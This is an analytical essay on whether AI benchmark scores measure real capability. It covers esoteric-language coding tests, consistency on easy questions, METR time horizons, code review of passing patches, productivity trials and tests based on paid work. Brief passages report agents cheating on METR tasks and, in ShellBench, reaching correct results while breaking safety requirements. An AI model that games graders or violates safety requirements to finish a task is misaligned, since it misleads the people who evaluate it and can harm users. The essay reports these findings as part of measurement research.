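An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that high scores on standard programming tests increasingly reflect memorisation rather than genuine reasoning. The revised abstract drops this claim and instead concludes that models fail to transfer their problem-solving to unfamiliar languages. This interpretation is better because models have had very little practice in these languages. In May 2026, GitHub had about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

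The errors also suggest a lack of practice. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's programs had syntax errors and never ran, so they don't show whether the model could find the right algorithm. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs had valid syntax. The model typically recognised the kind of algorithm it needed, then made a mistake translating it into code, such as being off by one memory cell.

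Three solved examples in the prompt added only 0.8 points on average. In an earlier study that Sharma and Chopra cite, examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Models apparently adapt more easily when a new language resembles one they know.

But the languages also make the problems harder. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the syntax is awkward by design, and that turning an algorithm into such a language takes a lot of symbolic reasoning even with the manual at hand. A Brainfuck programmer has to keep track of memory, which Python does automatically. The two versions therefore don't require quite the same ability, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the drop from 100% to 11% comes from a lack of practice.

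### What happened when models could run their programs

Newer results make it much harder to blame the low scores on missing reasoning. In March 2026, the EsoLang-Bench project site reported that coding agents with interpreters, the software that runs the programs, reached at most 13.8% on Brainfuck. By June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) had tested six agents on four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The agents could run their programs as often as they liked, keep files from one problem to the next, and submit three answers per problem.

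| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Brainfuck | Average of four languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 78.2% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 2.5% on Brainfuck and 0% on Whitespace when it had to write each program in a single attempt. Five rounds of feedback on its errors raised its Brainfuck score only to 6.2%. With tools, it scored 98.8% on Brainfuck and 100% on Whitespace. The low scores were therefore poor evidence that it couldn't reason about the problems.

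The two best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing Brainfuck directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 directly wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, and this code passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse working code, so it no longer had to track everything symbol by symbol.

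To check that metaprogramming caused the improvement, the researchers banned it. Opus 4.6 then solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. When the agents could generate Brainfuck from JavaScript or Rust instead of Python, they kept most or all of the gain. With the ban, GPT-5.4 still solved 36% of the problems, far above its original 2.5%, so metaprogramming doesn't explain the whole improvement.

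Metaprogramming defeats the purpose of the test if the aim is to measure skill at writing Brainfuck by hand. But Sharma and colleagues want to know whether an agent can produce working programs in an unfamiliar language, as it might have to with a company's private one, and writing a generator is a sensible way to do that.

Written advice to use the technique hardly helped the weaker agents. A small library of Python code for building generators, with no solutions to the problems, raised Sonnet 4.6 from 12 Brainfuck problems solved to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. Apparently, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use such tools but not build them, while Haiku could do neither. A low score on the benchmark can therefore reflect different weaknesses.

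Scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by only 6.6 points across the six agents, compared with 88.4 points on the strange languages. Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that familiar tests hide differences in ability. They are partly right, but a wider spread doesn't by itself make a test better. An agent that discovers how to generate Brainfuck can solve dozens of problems with the same code, so one insight can raise its score by more than 50 points. Also, the companies reported the SWE-bench scores themselves and may have used different setups.

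Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) is further evidence that models can work in unfamiliar languages. It gave 16 models the manual for a puzzle game with its own tiny programming language, in which a program is better if it uses fewer time steps, processors or instructions. In 18 of the 55 puzzles, at least one model found a better trade-off between these goals than any player had published in a decade of optimising, and three programs set outright speed records. The models may have seen players' solutions in training, but they couldn't have copied these programs from them. Players then improved on most of the models' programs within days.

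### Easy questions and consistent answers

While the programming experiments made familiar problems harder, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that people find easy. It contains 544 questions, written in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

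The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants of a question.

An average score doesn't show how consistently a model answers each question. Suppose two models average 97% on a test of 100 questions. The first always gets the same 97 questions right. The second has a 97% chance of getting each question right on every try. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row, the first model still scores 97%, while the second is expected to score 89%, or 54% if the requirement is 20 times in a row. A user can learn to avoid the three questions that the first model always gets wrong, but can't tell in advance when the second will fail.

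The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues excluded starting questions that all five models got right on all four tries, and kept only those where a failure would look absurd to people. Many of the remaining questions may be ones that models get wrong only occasionally, which widens the gap between success on a single try and consistent success. The results are good evidence that such failures exist, but weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

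Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. If a model misses the steam in the question about mugs, its wrong answer isn't evidence that it can't count to four. Letting models reason for longer also helped much less with images than with text and symbols, which suggests that most of the failures came from poor vision rather than a lack of elementary reasoning.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

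Ruan and colleagues found that models doing well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this pattern. People's scores on different mental tests also tend to rise together, which led psychologists to propose a general factor of intelligence. Models might have something similar, but their scores could also rise together because developers train them in similar ways or because the tests resemble one another.

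If models have a general ability, improving it should help with tasks that developers never prepared them for. GPT-5.4 fits this prediction, since it used its skill in Python to succeed with Brainfuck, a language it hardly knew. Among the six agents in the table, scores on SWE-bench Verified correlate with scores on the strange languages at about 0.7. This correlation is very weak evidence, though, because with only six agents the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97.

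Training improvements that raise many scores at once could produce the same pattern without any general ability. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, if developers use more compute and better data for every new model, its law and programming scores may both rise even if the two skills have nothing in common. This happens to some extent, since in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, equal practice removed the newer models' lead on both MMLU and GSM8K.

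*CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published experiments about human thinking, offers indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from different companies, yet they tended to match people's answers on the same experiments. Faulty experiments probably don't explain most of the mismatches. When new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their average answers agreed closely with the original ones (mean R² = 0.84), while Gemini's agreed less well (0.62). The two models may share weaknesses because they were trained similarly, or because some experiments are hard for any language model.

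There is also good evidence that many tests resemble one another. In Bean and colleagues' review, about 40% of benchmarks reused existing material, and 81% scored answers at least partly by exact matching. So scores on two tests about different subjects can rise together because models have learned a format both tests use, such as lettered answer options.

Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capabilities. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. The correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is invalid, because a more capable model might be safer in some ways, for example by understanding instructions better. But the test's makers would need to show that it measures something beyond capability.

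Training models on one skill and testing them on another can separate these explanations better than correlations can. When Spiesberger and colleagues did this, gains carried over between two programming tests but not between two tests based on mystery stories, although the models were small and the training was narrow. A single general score is therefore a useful summary of how today's models compare, but it isn't strong evidence of a single underlying ability. It can also be very misleading about a particular task. Kimi K2.5 was less than 3 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but 76 points behind on the strange languages.

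## Do higher scores mean more useful work?

A percentage score gives an employer little idea of how much work a model could take over. METR designed the time horizon to address this problem, and it has become one of the most quoted and most disputed measures in AI.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long.

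METR then runs a model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes people, H is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, that chance is 50%. The curve depends on the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two moves a task as far along the curve as going from ten hours to twenty.

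The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports two points on one such curve. METR first estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points give a b of about 0.58, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 96% |
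| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The 50% horizon is almost 11 times as long as the 80% horizon because the curve is so flat. Someone who can accept one failure in five should therefore plan around half-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a length of about seven seconds, but this number is meaningless. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would never reach 99%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

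A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people, not by how long the model can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

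### A trend that depends on the tasks

METR's original paper, in March 2025, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it a little more than tripled each year. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The estimated doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but the estimate for 2023 onward fell from 165 days to 131, which is about sevenfold growth a year.

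The change came mostly from the tasks. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than before and one GPT-4 version's was 57% shorter, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new doubling time is still within the old one's confidence interval.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's trend on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The estimates of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so they do not by themselves show a steady acceleration. When METR counted only from 2024, the January data already gave a doubling time of 89 days, which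 is shorter than the November figure.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 5 to 66 hours, to a shortage of tasks hard enough for the model. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks of about that length and longer.

Suppose a model passes five of ten tasks of about the right length. The standard error of its success rate is 16 percentage points. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, a model with a true success rate of 66% on those tasks has a horizon three times as long as a model with a rate of 50%. So one or two extra passes, which could be luck, can add many hours to the estimate.

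With so little data, the choice of statistical method also matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Correcting it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes with the January tasks, then fell to about 4.9 hours in the figures in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR calls any estimate above 16 hours on the January set unreliable. The treatment of cheating can change a model's horizon more than any of these factors, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

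### Whose time, and on what kind of task?

Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, and Gary Marcus doubt that METR's chart measures what its readers think it does. They object that the human completion times come from a small group of people and are used to measure difficulty, that the tasks are too tidy, and that the grading is automatic.

METR largely accepts the point about people. Its contractors start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who does. When METR gave contractors some real problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor 27 hours might therefore take an afternoon or less for the person who would normally do it.

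If the overestimate is the same factor for short and long tasks, it doesn't affect the doubling time, but models reach each level later than the chart shows. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 5 delays them by about eight months and a factor of 18 by 15 months. But knowledge of a project may well save more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the trend is also too steep. The January data are a poor check on this, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

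Some of METR's choices make the horizons shorter instead. It leaves out attempts in which a person failed. Kwa notes that counting a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours would raise the task lengths, and so the horizons. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise them by about 25%.

A harder objection to answer is that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty for a computer. Copying out a telephone directory takes a person days and a computer almost no time. People can see at a glance which coffee mugs in a picture have no steam, but leading models still make mistakes on this question. METR excludes tasks like the first by counting only work that can't be split into independent pieces, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Within METR's set,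 models fail more often as tasks get longer, so human time predicts difficulty reasonably well there. METR doesn't think this carries over to other work, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The 27-hour figure should therefore be reported as 27 hours of software work.

METR also agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. Each has complete instructions and a definite test of success, and none requires negotiating with a colleague. In the original paper, agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR's main reply is that agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. This is only partly reassuring, because a program could grade even the messier tasks.

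Kwa also warns against converting horizons directly into labour saved. Some work is worth handing over only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent that needs help half as often may run into more complicated problems each time, which take a person longer to fix.

### When the tests pass but the code isn't good enough

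Researchers can test the objection to automatic grading more directly than the others, by asking people to review code that has already passed. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use. It lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was badly written. METR estimated that fixing it would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need to do the whole task.

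In a larger study in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, according to METR's *Notes*. That estimate already adjusts for how strict the maintainers were with human work, since they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes when they reviewed them in the same way.

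If that rate held for a model that scores 80%, only about 40% of its patches would be acceptable as they stood. The gap is far larger than the share of passing patches that other researchers found to be wrong, because a patch can work and still be clumsy or ignore the project's conventions. But the agents had no chance to revise rejected patches in response to comments, as a human programmer would. They also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR concludes only that a naive reading of scores may overestimate how useful agents are without feedback or a better setup.

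### Do developers finish sooner with AI?

Code that needs half an hour of repair may still save time, and a controlled trial can test whether it does. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and they took 19% longer when they could use it.

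The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is the study's most lasting result, because it shows that people who use these tools every day can be wrong even about whether the tools help. The 19% slowdown itself is out of date. It applied to expert developers working on code they knew very well, mostly using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the better of which had a time horizon of about an hour.

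METR started a second trial in August 2025, but by February 2026 had decided that it couldn't trust the data. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some of their jobs. Suppose a developer expects AI to cut one four-hour job to one hour, and another to three and a half. If they submit the first job, there is an even chance that they will have to do it without AI and lose three hours. If developers hold back such jobs, the trial measures AI mainly on the jobs where it helps least.

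Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes it unclear how much time they spent on any one job. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but these figures may be unreliable and both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Developers' growing reluctance to work without AI is some evidence of that, although the first trial is a good reason not to rely on their impressions.

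Counting output can also overstate how much useful work AI adds. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. Some of the extra code is presumably work that nobody would have bothered with when code took more effort to write.

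### Tests based on paid work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) goes beyond programming. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, from 44 occupations, supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering drawing. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

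Claude Opus 4.1 came first at launch with 47.6%. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 reached 83.0% in March 2026. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score a little over 50% (55% if 10% of comparisons were ties), and 83% is well above that. But the model produces the work in one go, from a full description of the task and all the files it needs. Someone has already found out what the client wants, which can be most of the job.

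The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, gave a very different result. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and video games. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

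People graded both tests, so automatic grading can't explain the difference, and the tests came out within weeks of each other. The projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer, taking people a median of 11.5 hours, compared with an average of about seven in GDPval. They also depended much more on images, video and three-dimensional models, where agents were weak. At the time, GPT-5's horizon on software tasks was a little over two hours, so a very low success rate on long, less familiar projects isn't surprising. Horizons have grown roughly tenfold since, so the 2.5% success rate is a poor guide to what agents could do with the same projects now.

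Current agents still have trouble with messy work, though. ShellBench tests them on personal errands in an environment full of emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which draws on TechCrunch, reports that the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three of its runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result broke a safety requirement along the way, which a grader that checked only the result would have missed.

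### What happens inside AI companies

The closest thing to a time horizon for real work comes from OpenAI's own researchers. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Fitting METR's curve to these numbers, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Much of that gap may come from the difference between an OpenAI researcher's time and a contractor's, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code.

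The 80% horizon looks worse. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for vague requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Naam calculates that an extrapolation of METR's chart is 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Even a tenfold difference between contractors and experts would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

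Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The rough curves fitted above also show slow growth, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, although these estimates extrapolate well beyond the task lengths the curves are based on. Models seem to have become much better at long tasks while remaining nearly as likely to fail at short ones. That would make sense if many failures on short tasks have little to do with difficulty, for instance when the agent misunderstands the request or lacks access to something it needs. A longer 50% horizon would then exaggerate how much work people can hand over without checking it.

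Agents' success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. The success rate of OpenAI's agents was 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

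Cost is another way to compare agents with people. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement; below that budget, the AI would achieve more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took people about 16 hours, or $2,500, mostly spent on ideas that failed.

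METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. These gains are small for a problem that suits AI unusually well, since every attempt can be graded by timing it. But the volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and models from two generations earlier could contribute nothing.

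### Work that nobody can grade automatically

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning depends on checking attempts. Epoch AI cautions that the faster progress it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check.

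Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks. They also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a much lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

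These findings are compatible with a growing gap between the two kinds of work, because models can improve at both and still improve faster at the checkable kind. But they don't establish that the gap is growing, since nobody has a scale for comparing a gain in judging philosophy with a gain in writing code. The complete failure at designing evaluations is also hard to interpret, because "useful to METR's staff" is an all-or-nothing standard, like exact match in arithmetic, and designs could get a good deal better before the first one met it.
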